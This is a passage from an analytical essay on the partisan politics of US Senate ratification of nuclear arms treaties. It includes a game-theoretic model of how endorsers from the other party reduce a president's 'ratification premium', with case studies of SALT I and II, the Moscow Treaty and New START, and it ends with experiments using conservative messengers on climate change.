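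In April the commissioners offered something to each side. They recommended placing 100 MX missiles in existing silos, which the administration wanted, along with a new small missile carrying a single warhead and negotiations to limit warheads instead of launchers. An attacker who uses two warheads to destroy a missile carrying ten destroys eight more than it uses, so large missiles give each side a reason to strike first. The small missile was meant to reduce that incentive, because an attacker gains nothing by using one or two warheads to destroy one.

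Les Aspin, Al Gore and other Democrats who specialised in defence offered to vote for the MX missile if the administration changed its position in arms talks. Congress released the money in May 1983, three weeks after the House had passed the freeze, and dozens of Democrats voted for both. The administration loosened its proposals that summer, but the Soviet negotiators walked out at the end of the year, when new American missiles arrived in Western Europe. Freeze campaigners complained that Aspin and Gore had traded a real missile for a promise. Congress limited the MX to 50 missiles in 1985. The bargain produced no treaty, but it showed that a Republican administration needed Democratic votes for its weapons and would adjust its arms proposals to get them.

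### The Senate Arms Control Observer Group

In January 1985 the Senate unanimously passed a resolution creating the Arms Control Observer Group, which gave it a formal place in arms control negotiations. The Republican leader, Bob Dole, and the Democratic leader, Robert Byrd, wrote the resolution. The Senate had still not approved three arms treaties signed in the 1970s. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group*, Byrd blamed the process, because the Foreign Relations Committee became expert on a treaty while most senators began to study it only after the negotiators had finished.

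*Dole, Byrd Select Senate Observers for Arms Talks with Soviets* (Office of Senator Bob Dole, 1985) names ten members of the observer group. The Republicans were Ted Stevens (chairman), Malcolm Wallop, Barry Goldwater, Richard Lugar and Don Nickles. The Democrats were Sam Nunn (co-chairman), Claiborne Pell, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, Edward Kennedy and Al Gore. Dole and Byrd also belonged because of the offices they held. The Federation of American Scientists lists John Warner in place of Goldwater, who retired two years later. The group ranged from Kennedy, who had sponsored the freeze, to Wallop, who in 1987 published *The Arms Control Delusion* with Angelo Codevilla.

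Members took turns joining the American delegation as official observers, starting in Geneva in March 1985. They questioned the negotiators in private, gave their own views and could talk informally with the Soviet delegates. They and their staff also received closed briefings, and some staff could read classified papers. Nunn said the aim was for the Senate to carry out the "advice half" of its constitutional duty to advise and consent.

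The group's first real test was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It required the two countries to destroy 2,611 ground-launched missiles. The Senate approved it 93 to 5 in May 1988, though even optimistic supporters had expected about ten senators to oppose it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. Conservatives led by Jesse Helms tried ten times to amend the text and never won more than 26 votes, the newspaper reported in *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*.

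Democrats did much to get Reagan's treaty through in time for his summit in Moscow, while some conservative Republicans were content to let the debate drag on. In return, Democrats won a condition that no president could change the Senate's interpretation of the treaty without the Senate's consent. They wanted it because the administration was trying to reinterpret the ABM Treaty to allow tests of a new missile defence system. Twenty Republicans also supported the condition.

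Wallop was the only original observer to oppose either the INF Treaty or START I, the 1991 treaty that cut both countries' long-range arsenals. He was one of the five senators who voted against the INF Treaty. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1992) shows that he also opposed START I and that Gore, then running for vice president, did not vote on it. The Federation of American Scientists incorrectly states that every original observer voted for both treaties.

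### Senate votes by party

The percentages below come from Kreps and colleagues and count only senators who voted.

| Treaty | Signed by | Senate vote | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Nixon (R) | 1972, 88–2 | 98% | 98% | 0 |
| INF Treaty | Reagan (R) | 1988, 93–5 | 98% | 91% | 7 |
| START I | George H. W. Bush (R) | 1992, 93–6 | 98% | 88% | 10 |
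| START II | George H. W. Bush (R) | 1996, 87–4 | 100% | 91% | 9 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Clinton (D) | 1999, 48–51 | 100% | 7% | 93 |
| SORT | George W. Bush (R) | 2003, 95–0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| New START | Obama (D) | 2010, 71–26 | 90% | 32% | 58 |

Kreps and colleagues date the START I vote to 1994, the year the treaty took effect, but the Senate voted on 1 October 1992. Their figures for New START also look slightly wrong. Thirteen Republicans voted for it, so the other 58 votes in favour came from Democrats and the two independents who sat with them, who together held 58 seats. Support must therefore have been 100% in that group and 33% among Republicans, a gap of 67 points.

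Republican presidents signed every treaty in the table on which the parties nearly agreed. Bush signed START II, and the Senate approved it three years into the presidency of the Democrat Bill Clinton. Republican senators were evidently willing to approve a treaty under a Democratic president if a Republican had negotiated it. They had once been more willing to support treaties signed by Democrats. In 1963, 76% of Republican senators voted for John F. Kennedy's treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

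### Why Republican support came back

A treaty needs a foreign leader and a US president willing to sign it, and the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The main explanations of the recovery concern different requirements, so some of them can be separated.

Gorbachev's contribution is the easiest to isolate, because Reagan and his offer stayed much the same while the Soviet leader changed. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the missiles the United States planned to send to Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its own missiles of similar range. Three Soviet leaders in turn refused. Gorbachev, who took office in March 1985, eventually accepted nearly the same terms, although they required him to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans. He also gave way on inspections and on whether British and French weapons should count.

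Gorbachev's arrival does not explain why the Senate trusted the deal. The political scientist Michael Goldfien argued in *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025) that the two leaders' opposite reputations worked together. Voters know less than their leaders about a foreign rival. When a dove, a politician who generally favours compromise, proposes an agreement, voters cannot tell whether the moment is right or the dove would have proposed it anyway. The same proposal from a hawk, who usually favours confrontation, gives them stronger evidence that the moment is right. A dictator does not need to persuade voters, so a dove who runs a dictatorship can simply pursue peace. Goldfien therefore expects reconciliation to be most likely when an elected hawk faces an unelected dove.

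The Cold War evidence fits this pattern. Public approval of Carter's Soviet policy fell as he sought cooperation, while approval of Reagan's surged when he began to deal with Moscow. Gorbachev replaced his hardline foreign minister without worrying about public opinion. He also came to see Reagan's reputation as a hawk as an advantage, and Nixon encouraged this view in July 1986 by advising him not to wait for a more dovish president. Goldfien finds the same pairing in the peace between Egypt and Israel in the late 1970s, with Menachem Begin as the elected hawk and Anwar Sadat as the unelected dove.

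Both of Goldfien's cases ended in agreement, however. He chose them because they differ in geography, the balance of power and whether the rivals were fighting over territory, which makes it less likely that any one of these factors explains both outcomes. But without failures to compare, the cases cannot show how much each leader contributed, or whether a more dovish American president could have reached the same agreement with Gorbachev. Goldfien acknowledges that his design does not track how outcomes change when leaders change, and suggests testing the theory on the full set of international rivalries.

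Reagan's own change of mind is much harder to separate from the pressure of the freeze. He had long disliked nuclear weapons. In January 1984, he gave a conciliatory television speech about ordinary Americans and Russians sharing a shelter from the rain. That was more than a year before Gorbachev took power, so he was not merely responding to a friendlier Soviet leader. But he gave the speech at the start of an election year, soon after the freeze resolution passed the House and two months after a NATO exercise alarmed Moscow. Any of these could have influenced him, and they all happened within about nine months. A later diary entry does suggest that public opinion mattered. When Gorbachev proposed deep nuclear cuts, Reagan wrote, "We'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down."

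Supporters of Reagan's military build-up make a good argument against crediting the freeze campaign with the INF Treaty, which eliminated missiles that both sides had already deployed. If both sides had stopped deploying weapons in 1982, the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe would have stayed, and the Americans would have had no missiles of their own there to trade for their removal. The campaign probably still helped to make Reagan want an agreement.

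The Observer Group has the weakest claim. The INF Treaty won 27 more votes than it needed, so the ten observers did not decide the result. They may have reassured colleagues early on, but the Federation of American Scientists concedes that this is difficult to demonstrate, because both parties already saw arms control as vital when the group was most active. The Senate had approved the ABM Treaty almost unanimously without such a group. Wallop had two years of access to the INF talks as a member and remained just as opposed. The group is best understood as a way for senators who were open to a treaty to become comfortable with it.

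### The test-ban defeat

The recovery lasted at least until January 1996, when START II passed, but it had never been complete on nuclear testing. In August 1992, against President Bush's wishes, the Senate voted 68 to 26 to suspend American tests for nine months and end them after 1996. The Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* reported 51 Democrats and 17 Republicans in favour, and 3 Democrats and 23 Republicans against. The gap between the parties was 52 points, compared with only 10 on START I two months later. Hatfield, who had sponsored the freeze ten years earlier, was one of the sponsors. The United States conducted its last test explosion that September, and no president resumed testing in the next thirty years. An end to testing, one of the freeze campaign's three demands, thus became lasting American policy without a treaty.

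Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, in 1996. Helms, by then chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings on it and said it would have to wait behind the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and changes to the ABM Treaty. Democrats campaigned for a vote. In the autumn of 1999 the Republican leader, Trent Lott, offered them one within about two weeks, and they accepted before realising that Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, already had enough votes to defeat the treaty. Warner and Moynihan collected the signatures of 62 senators who wanted a postponement, but a few conservatives blocked it. On 13 October, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against.

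The opponents doubted that monitors could detect very small tests and that American warheads would stay reliable without testing. These concerns were serious, and not only enemies of arms control held them. The Congressional Record lists Stevens, Lugar, Warner and Nickles, all veterans of the Observer Group, among the no votes. But the share of Republican senators willing to end testing had fallen from 43% in 1992 to 7%, although the means of detecting tests had not got worse. A permanent treaty was a bigger commitment than the 1992 measure, some moderate Republicans had left the Senate, and the Senate had tried Clinton after his impeachment only eight months earlier. The haste also hurt the treaty's chances. The Senate had spent five months examining the INF Treaty and found flaws that the secretary of state went back to Geneva to settle with the Soviets.

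### The Observer Group's successor

In the same year Lott widened the Observer Group's remit to include missile defence and export controls and renamed it the National Security Working Group. It did little under George W. Bush, who negotiated few binding treaties. Senators revived it in July 2009, when the Obama administration began briefing them on New START, a successor to the 1991 treaty. About half of those invited attended. Kyl used the meetings to look for weaknesses in the administration's case and expose them in front of his colleagues. Only four of the 13 Republicans who voted for New START in December 2010 belonged to the group, and the administration had by then promised billions more for the nuclear arsenal.

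Two arms-control organisations explain the change differently. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Thoughts on Strengthening Senate Oversight of Nuclear Arms Control* (2013) attributes the original group's success to its design. The group started long before any vote, and senators felt that the negotiators took their concerns seriously. On this view, a well-run group could work again. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the original group worked because its members believed arms control could serve American interests and wanted the group to succeed. The events of 2009 favour the Federation's explanation, since the briefings began nine months before Obama signed the treaty but did not win broad Republican support.

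In a December 2010 Pew survey cited by Kreps and colleagues, a majority supported New START, but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. In 1982, a senator who opposed arms control could expect to hear from freeze supporters at home. By 2010, Republican senators had little to fear from voters if they opposed a treaty, and helping Obama carried some risk.

### Withdrawals and the end of New START

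Presidents also withdrew, without needing a vote, from treaties that earlier Senates had approved. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences, and Donald Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019, citing a Russian missile that the Obama administration had already judged a violation. The Democrats' 1988 condition kept presidents from reinterpreting the INF Treaty without the Senate, but it did not stop them from leaving it. Goldwater, later one of the original observers, had sued in 1979 to stop Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan on his own authority, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case.

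That left New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It was due to expire in February 2021 after ten years, but Joe Biden extended it by five years two weeks after his inauguration. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, and both sides stopped exchanging data. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that members of the House Armed Services Committee called Biden's extension "naive" that year.

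The second loss was only partly partisan, because arms controllers were also losing some Democrats. In late 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress recommended options for expanding the American arsenal, largely because China was building up its arsenal while Russia modernised. In June 2024 a Biden administration official said the United States might need more deployed weapons within a few years.

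New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty limit on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The previous September, Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year. Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and on the day the treaty expired he said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). His officials want a treaty to cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China has refused to join such talks.

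Democrats in both houses introduced resolutions urging Trump to negotiate a successor with Russia, discuss nuclear risks with China and not increase the number of deployed weapons. Two senior Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee had written to the State Department in January that they were ready to help the administration "modernize arms-control approaches". Some conservative specialists would abandon arms control agreements. David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, proposed this at a symposium that the National Institute for Public Policy published as *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026).

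By March 2026, the parties disagreed mainly about whether to keep the old limits while seeking new ones. Republican leaders had not rejected treaties in principle, and President Trump said he wanted one. Senate votes since 1972 suggest that most senators of both parties would approve a treaty he signed. Advocates have much less reason to expect such support for a treaty signed by the next Democratic president.

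## Why an endorsement from the other side works, and what it costs

Republican senators considering a Democratic president's arms treaty have the same problem as the voters in Goldfien's account, because they cannot tell whether he would have signed it even if it were a bad deal. This is a credibility gap: the audience doubts an advocate who they think would favour the policy whatever the facts. Kreps and colleagues cite the old saying that only Nixon, with his record as an anti-communist, could have gone to China in 1972. They argue that Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat he beat in 1968, could have gone too, but "his ticket would have been more expensive". They use the term ratification premium for the extra concession a president seen as soft on defence must make to get an arms treaty approved.

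### The model

The argument rests on a mathematical model with three players: a president who negotiates a treaty, a pivotal legislator whose vote decides whether the treaty gets two-thirds of the Senate, and an endorser, who is a legislator specialising in defence. The other country will either comply with the treaty or cheat. The president and the endorser know which, but the pivotal legislator can only estimate the odds.

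Each player weighs military strength against everything else the country could buy, using this formula:

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of national resources that goes to the armed forces, and f is the same share for the rival country. The first part, 1 − m, is what remains for ordinary consumption. The second part is the country's share of whatever the two countries are competing over, which grows as its forces grow relative to its rival's. A person's g is how much they care about that contest, so a hawk has a higher g than a dove.

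Some invented numbers show where the credibility gap comes from. Suppose the United States spends 20% of its resources on its forces and its rival spends 10%. A hawk with a g of 0.9 thinks 20% is right, while a dove with a g of 0.625 would prefer 15%. If a treaty led the rival to halve its spending, the hawk would want to spend about 16% and the dove about 13%. If the rival then cheated, the hawk would regret the cut, but the dove would still prefer 13% to 20%. The dove would therefore gain even from a treaty he knew the rival would break, so senators learn little from his signature.

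In the game, chance first decides whether the other country will comply with a treaty. The president then proposes one, and the other country accepts if the American cuts are deep enough. Next, the endorser supports the treaty or refuses to, and the pivotal legislator votes. If the treaty passes, the United States makes its cuts, but the other country makes its own only if it is the kind that complies. A Senate rejection hurts the president politically, and legislators from the other party benefit from denying the president a victory.

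In this model, the most hawkish presidents sign no treaty because the other country wants bigger cuts than they will make. Moderate presidents, including mild doves, sign only when a treaty is safe, so their signature is enough to reassure the Senate. A signature is not enough only when the president is so dovish that, even if the other country cheated, he would make the deepest cuts the Senate could accept.

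### A worked example

This is a simplified example with invented payoffs. A legislator thinks there is a 60% chance that the other country will comply. A safe treaty is worth +1 to her, an unsafe one −2, and no treaty 0.

| What the legislator sees | Her estimate that the treaty is safe | Value to her | Her vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dove signs, and no informed colleague gives a view | 60% | −0.2 | No |
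| A dove signs, and the endorser supports the treaty | 100% | +1 | Yes |
| A dove signs, and the endorser refuses | 0% | −2 | No |
| A president who signs only safe treaties signs | 100% | +1 | Yes |

The first value is 0.6 × 1 plus 0.4 × −2, which is −0.2. To vote for the treaty on a dove's word, the legislator would need to think it at least two-thirds likely to be safe. The endorser supports only safe treaties, so if he supports this one, she knows it is safe. The legislator gains as well. Without him, she rejects every treaty the dove brings and gets 0. With him, she gets a safe treaty 60% of the time, worth an average of 0.6 to her.

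The endorser in the table asks for nothing in return for his support. In practice, legislators who specialise in defence tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, and such an endorser may dislike even a safe treaty because it cuts too deeply. Suppose he values a safe treaty at −0.5 and an unsafe one at −3. The president can win his support by offering something else he wants, such as new weapons that the treaty does not limit. He will support a safe treaty if the offer is worth more than 0.5 to him, but an unsafe one only if it is worth more than 3.

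This difference explains why an endorsement can be informative even when everybody knows the president bought it. If the price was 1, the legislator can infer that the treaty is safe, because the endorser would have refused that price for an unsafe one. If it was 4, she should worry, because a president with a safe treaty had no need to pay so much. Kreps and colleagues prove the general version in an appendix, where they also show that more dovish presidents propose deeper cuts and pay more to have them endorsed.

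A president could instead offer the concession to the pivotal legislator, but it would have to be larger. She does not know whether the treaty is safe, so the concession would have to be so large that a president with an unsafe treaty would not make the same offer. The endorser already knows, so his concession would only have to make up for his dislike of the treaty.

Polarisation increases the concession an endorser requires. If he belongs to the other party and would gain 1 by handing the president a defeat, the minimum he will accept for endorsing a safe treaty rises from 0.5 to 1.5. A president who values the treaty at 1.2 would have conceded 0.5 but will now take his chances without an endorsement. Observers cannot tell whether the endorser is holding out from partisanship or conviction, because in the model a partisan moderate behaves exactly like a sincere hawk.

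As polarisation makes the Senate's pivotal member more hawkish or more partisan, she sees more presidents as doves, and the deepest cuts any of them can get through the Senate become smaller. Democratic presidents also have more reason to avoid the Senate by making executive agreements, which need no treaty vote. Barack Obama did not submit the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a treaty, and Donald Trump abandoned it three years later.

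The weakest assumption is that the legislator can tell whether a price is safe or unsafe. She can in the example because she has the numbers, but a real senator who sees a budget promise of several billion dollars has to guess. The endorser's reputation for refusing bad treaties probably matters more to her than the exact sum.

### SALT I and SALT II

Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties. Each pair has similar terms but one Republican and one Democratic president. In the first pair, Nixon conceded very little to win support for SALT I. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, made a late demand for new weapons, and he agreed to spend more on the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. His adviser Henry Kissinger later wrote that the administration was "determined to do anyway" what the chiefs asked, and Nixon had requested extra money for Trident before he signed.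 Senator Henry Jackson, who spoke for hawks in both parties, settled for a promise that the next treaty would set equal limits. The House approved the agreement by 329 votes to 7.

Carter also won over the Joint Chiefs without much trouble, but he then needed an endorser in the Senate. Jackson was the obvious choice. The administration had let his protégé, General Edward Rowny, represent the chiefs in the negotiations, but Rowny resigned just before the signing and Jackson denounced the treaty. Howard Baker, the Republican leader, had helped Carter with the Panama Canal treaty, but he wanted to run for president. White House aides noted in May 1979 that Baker's eyes were "firmly on 1980", and he announced his opposition the next month.

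That left Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat from Georgia whose views on military matters influenced undecided senators. Lawton Chiles of Florida told a reporter that SALT made his head hurt, and that in such cases "you look around for somebody you can trust". Nunn said he could support the treaty if Carter increased the defence budget. In August he and two colleagues asked for growth of at least 4 to 5% a year after inflation. Carter had requested 3% and publicly resisted a larger increase, but in December he announced a rise of about 4%.

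Nunn was still not satisfied, and five days later he and 18 other senators wrote to Carter about America's declining strength relative to the Soviet Union. But he had voted against releasing a hostile report by the Armed Services Committee, and colleagues thought he was leaning towards the treaty. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the bargaining. The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whom Kreps and colleagues cite, concluded that the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in mid to late August.

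Nobody can check that conclusion, because Carter never got the endorsement he was bargaining for. SALT II is therefore good evidence that a dove has to pay more than a hawk, but weak evidence that paying would have worked. It also shows a risk missing from the model used by Kreps and colleagues, who assume that the president pays only if the treaty passes. Carter promised the extra money two weeks before the invasion and got no treaty.

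### The Moscow Treaty and New START

George W. Bush's negotiators finished the 2002 Moscow Treaty, also called SORT, in about five months. It limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads by 2012, but it did not require either side to destroy any and had no inspection system of its own. Democratic senator John Kerry called it "flimsy" and proposed amendments to strengthen verification, which the Senate rejected 50 to 45. Democrats who wanted deeper cuts preferred this treaty to none, and no senator voted against it. Bush did not have to make extra concessions to get it ratified.

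New START, which Obama signed on 8 April 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 warheads. The cut was smaller than it looked, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2010), a Republican senator from Maine called the treaty a modest agreement that did not require the destruction of a single nuclear weapon. Even so, Obama had a harder time than Bush winning over legislators. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia policy in the White House, told Kreps and colleagues that legislators would have accepted "trust us" from Bush but did not believe that Obama had made the best deal he could. Jeff Sessions, a Republican senator from Alabama, argued that someone who wanted a world without nuclear weapons could not be an effective negotiator.

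Obama needed at least nine Republican votes if every senator voted, and he began with Jon Kyl, who had organised the defeat of the test ban in 1999. Officials spoke or wrote to Kyl at least 30 times between August 2009 and November 2010. Other Republicans treated Kyl as their negotiator, and Lamar Alexander of Tennessee said that "when he talks, we listen".

Kyl mainly demanded money for the ageing laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. When Obama sent the treaty to the Senate in May 2010, he included a plan to spend $80 billion on these facilities over ten years. In November, after Republicans gained seats in the midterm elections, he raised the total to about $85 billion. The administration's *November 2010 Update to the National Defense Authorization Act of FY2010* (2010) set out $41.6 billion for 2012 to 2016, $4.1 billion more than previously planned. A further $100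 billion would update or replace the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry the warheads.

The true premium was smaller than these sums. Congress had provided $6.4 billion for the warhead programme in 2010. Ten years at that rate would have come to $64 billion, so about $21 billion was new money, before adjusting for inflation. Obama had asked for a rise of nearly 10% before he signed the treaty, and about $1 billion of the five-year plan was for the growing cost of contractors' pensions. Linton Brooks, who had run the programme under Bush, said "I'd have killed for that budget", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Even a Democratic president who didn't need votes for a treaty might well have funded some of this.

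Kyl still withdrew his support in November. The administration kept its offer open and turned to Bob Corker of Tennessee, who had voted for the treaty in committee in September. The Council for Livable World's *Analysis of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee passage of the New START* (2010) reported that the committee had approved it by 14 votes to 4, with three Republicans in favour, and that Corker wanted the administration to formalise the spending plan before the full Senate voted. Obama also promised in writing on 18 December that the treaty would not limit missile defences. Shortly before the final vote, Corker joked that he could call it the "Missile Defense and Nuclear Modernization Act of 2010", according to the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4904* (2010).

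Alexander's explanation of his vote is the best direct evidence of what persuaded a Republican. In the Congressional Record's *New START Treaty* (2010), he cited the warheads the United States would keep, the $85 billion plan to modernise them, inspections of Russian warheads, the military's assurances about missile defence, and the support of the last six Republican secretaries of state. He and three other senators who worked on spending bills had asked Obama to include the modernisation money in future budgets, and Obama's written promise to do so arrived the night before the speech.

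This fits the model, but one of the two most expensive new plants was to process uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the home state of both Alexander and Corker, at an estimated cost of $4.2 to $6.5 billion. Kreps and colleagues admit that if the payment also benefits the legislators whom the endorser is meant to reassure, a president could buy their votes even for an unsafe treaty. Other senators then learn less from those legislators' endorsements. The two Tennesseans may have supported the treaty because Kyl's bargaining had made it safer, because it brought construction work to their state, or both.

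Kyl voted no and got most of the money anyway. He had negotiated on behalf of his colleagues, so the money could win their votes even if it didn't win his. He also tried to make sure that Obama kept paying. In January 2011 he gave a speech on one of the Senate's conditions (*New START Treaty*, Congressional Record, 2011), which required the president, if spending fell short of the plan, to report how he would make up the difference and whether remaining in the treaty was still in the national interest.

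The comparison between the two treaties is imperfect. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, the parties were further apart in 2010 than in 2002, and New START gave the Senate more to examine because it contained a new inspection system. But these differences can't easily explain why Obama's concessions were all reassurances to hawks, or why Republican senators kept citing his wish for a world without nuclear weapons.

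### Whether the price defeats the purpose

Some supporters of arms control thought Carter and Obama had conceded too much. In March 1979 Senators George McGovern, Mark Hatfield and William Proxmire urged Carter not to violate the spirit of SALT by building more of the weapons it did not limit. Disarmament supporters criticised Obama for the same reason. In the model, a dove's treaty can lead to higher total military spending than a moderate dove's treaty with shallower cuts, because the dove accepts increases elsewhere in exchange for deeper cuts.

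Advocates sometimes had to promote the concessions themselves. The Arms Control Association wants fewer nuclear weapons, but its *New START and Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Management* described the $180 billion modernisation plan as "very robust". That was probably the right argument for its audience, but advocates who had spent 2010 praising the plan were in a poor position to oppose its costs later.

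Whether the bargain was worth it depends on what Congress would have spent without a treaty. The weapons were ageing, and senior military and civilian officials in both parties wanted to replace them, so much of the money would probably have come anyway. In exchange for the rest, the United States got limits and inspections that began in February 2011. Russia stopped cooperating with inspections in 2022 and the limits have since expired, but the modernisation programme that helped to pass the treaty has continued. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that operating and modernising American nuclear forces would cost $1.2 trillion over 30 years.

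Paying the premium also does little to help the next Democratic president. Voters notice a treaty more than the budget promises attached to it, so Kreps and colleagues expect the party to keep its dovish image even when its presidents spend more on weapons. Arms controllers would then have to pay again each time, and the price would rise as polarisation grows.

Trachtenberg (2021), a sceptic, argues in *Overselling and Underperforming* that administrations sold SALT I, SALT II and New START as good for security only if Congress also paid for new weapons. William Van Cleave, who had helped negotiate SALT I, saw an "apparent inconsistency" in this, since a treaty that made the country safer should not need so much compensation. This objection is not convincing by itself, because a senator can reasonably accept fewer warheads on condition that the remaining ones work, as Alexander did.

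Trachtenberg's point about broken expectations is stronger. He says the United States cut its stockpile by more than 75% after the Cold War and delayed replacing the rest, while Vladimir Putin claimed by 2020 to have modernised over 85% of Russia's long-range forces. The Obama administration gave hawks another grievance in 2012, when it postponed the second of the two big plants, a plutonium laboratory in New Mexico, for at least five years. If presidents promise weapons and deliver late, future endorsers will want firmer guarantees or refuse to help.

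The record of Russian violations also weakens the assumption that an endorser knows whether a treaty is safe. The senators who approved the INF Treaty in 1988 could not have known what a Russian government would do 25 years later. An endorser can vouch for a treaty's terms and the present government, but the treaty's safety also depends on what future governments do.

### What the endorser risks

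In the model, the endorser has no reason to fear his own voters, but real endorsers do. John McCain, who opposed the treaty, said during the debate that he knew how difficult it had been for Corker and other Republicans. Richard Lugar of Indiana took the largest risk. For a long time he was the only Republican senator who had declared support, according to the Council for a Livable World's *New Start Treaty* (2010). In 2012 he lost his primary by about 20 points to a challenger who attacked him for working with Obama. Lugar had also voted for Obama's Supreme Court nominees and no longer kept a house in Indiana, so the treaty was at most one of several reasons. Corker won re-election easily that year, as Alexander did in 2014.

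Senators with less to lose politically were easier to persuade. Three of the 13 Republicans who voted for New START were about to leave the Senate, and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska had just won re-election as a write-in candidate after losing her party's primary. Retired officials do not face re-election, but they also cannot vote in the Senate, and their former colleagues may think their views no longer represent the party's.

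This kind of bargain may be harder to make for other causes. Few organised interests care about arms control, so the president can deal with one or two specialists. Kreps and colleagues think climate change is similar, because it is also technical and legislators rely on experts, but they warn that issues with large winners and losers bring in more groups to satisfy. Clinton had to win over industries by exempting them from his energy tax, whereas Carter and Obama offered weapons that their treaties did not cover and so left the treaties' limits intact.

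### Whether the 2007 appeal won votes

*A World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, one of the best-known endorsements in arms control, appeared in the Wall Street Journal on 4 January 2007. It was signed by George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state; Henry Kissinger, who held the same post under Nixon and Ford; William Perry, Clinton's defence secretary; and Sam Nunn, a retired senator who had chaired the Armed Services Committee. The article called on the United States to make the elimination of nuclear weapons its goal, and listed steps towards it, including deep cuts in every country's arsenal, an end to short-range weapons designed for forward deployment, and a bipartisan process in the Senate to approve the test-ban treaty. It grew out of a conference that Shultz and the physicist Sidney Drell organised 20 years after Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik and discussed abolishing nuclear weapons.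 Several of Reagan's former diplomats added their names.

The appeal made a once-radical goal respectable, and Obama adopted it as president in 2009. But there is little sign that it won votes in the Senate. The test-ban treaty, the appeal's most specific legislative request, never came back for a vote. Sessions held the goal of zero nuclear weapons against Obama in 2010, although two Republican former secretaries of state had endorsed it three years earlier. If anything, the goal widened the gap between Republicans and a president they already considered a dove.

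The later endorsement of New START has a stronger claim to have worked. In 2010 the four men endorsed the treaty's aims in *Statement by George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger, and Sam Nunn* and said they hoped it would be approved after a careful review. In December Kissinger and Shultz joined three other Republican former secretaries of state, James Baker, Lawrence Eagleburger and Colin Powell, in an article asking Republicans to vote for it. They argued that the treaty provided for inspections and left the United States free to build missile defences, and that Obama had promised to modernise the arsenal. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's secretary of state, supported the treaty with conditions and praised Kyl for getting more money for modernisation, according to a speech in the Congressional Record (2010). So the money helped to win over the outside endorsers as well as the senators, and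 Alexander cited the support of all six former secretaries among his reasons for backing the treaty.

The 2010 article endorsed a particular treaty, which its signatories could have opposed, whereas the 2007 article endorsed an aim. An endorsement reassures sceptics when they believe the endorser would have refused a bad deal, and nobody can inspect an aim the way they can inspect a treaty. Advocates who worked on New START seem to have learned this. The Council for a Livable World singled out two endorsers, Baker and the former defence secretary James Schlesinger, a hawk who had opposed other arms treaties.

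Even so, endorsers won over only a minority. According to a speech in the Congressional Record (2010), ten Republican and five Democratic former secretaries of state or defence supported New START, and none publicly opposed it. Most Republican senators still voted no, and the treaty passed because it needed only nine Republican votes.

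## Messengers and coalitions from the other party's camp

The Republicans who endorsed New START were mostly speaking to other senators. Advocates who need wider public support can look for conservatives to carry their message to voters. Some have instead formed alliances with conservative organisations that want the same law for their own reasons. The evidence about messengers is better than the evidence about coalitions, because researchers can randomly choose who sees an advertisement but can't randomly assign coalitions to state legislatures. However, almost all the messenger experiments measure what the public thinks or does, not how representatives vote.

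### Conservative messengers on climate change

In the summer of 2019, the New Climate Voices campaign ran online videos in which conservatives argued that the world is warming and that people are causing it. The speakers were Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina; Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general who talked about bases at risk from rising seas; Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian; and Jerry Taylor, president of the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank.

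Matthew Goldberg and three colleagues helped develop the videos and then tested them in an experiment described by The Journalist's Resource. In two competitive congressional districts, one near St Louis and one near Atlanta, they randomly chose which ZIP codes would get the advertisements. Over the month-long campaign, people in those ZIP codes received about seven videos each. The researchers then surveyed 1,600 people, half of them in areas without the campaign.

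In the areas with advertisements, 40% of Republicans said global warming was happening, compared with 33% elsewhere. Republicans in those areas were also more likely to blame human activity (29% versus 19%) and to expect harm to future generations (41% versus 25%). Democrats moved in the same direction, by 6 points on the first question and 9 on the second, so the conservative speakers did not put them off.

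These are big effects for online advertising, but the survey included only 540 Republicans. If half of them lived in areas with the campaign, chance could easily produce a difference of 7 points, though hardly one of 16. The researchers did not measure how long the effects lasted or test the videos in heavily Republican districts. The campaign also targeted conservatives who were neither alarmed about climate change nor dismissive of it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*. Goldberg told Grist that persuasion works better on people in the political middle.

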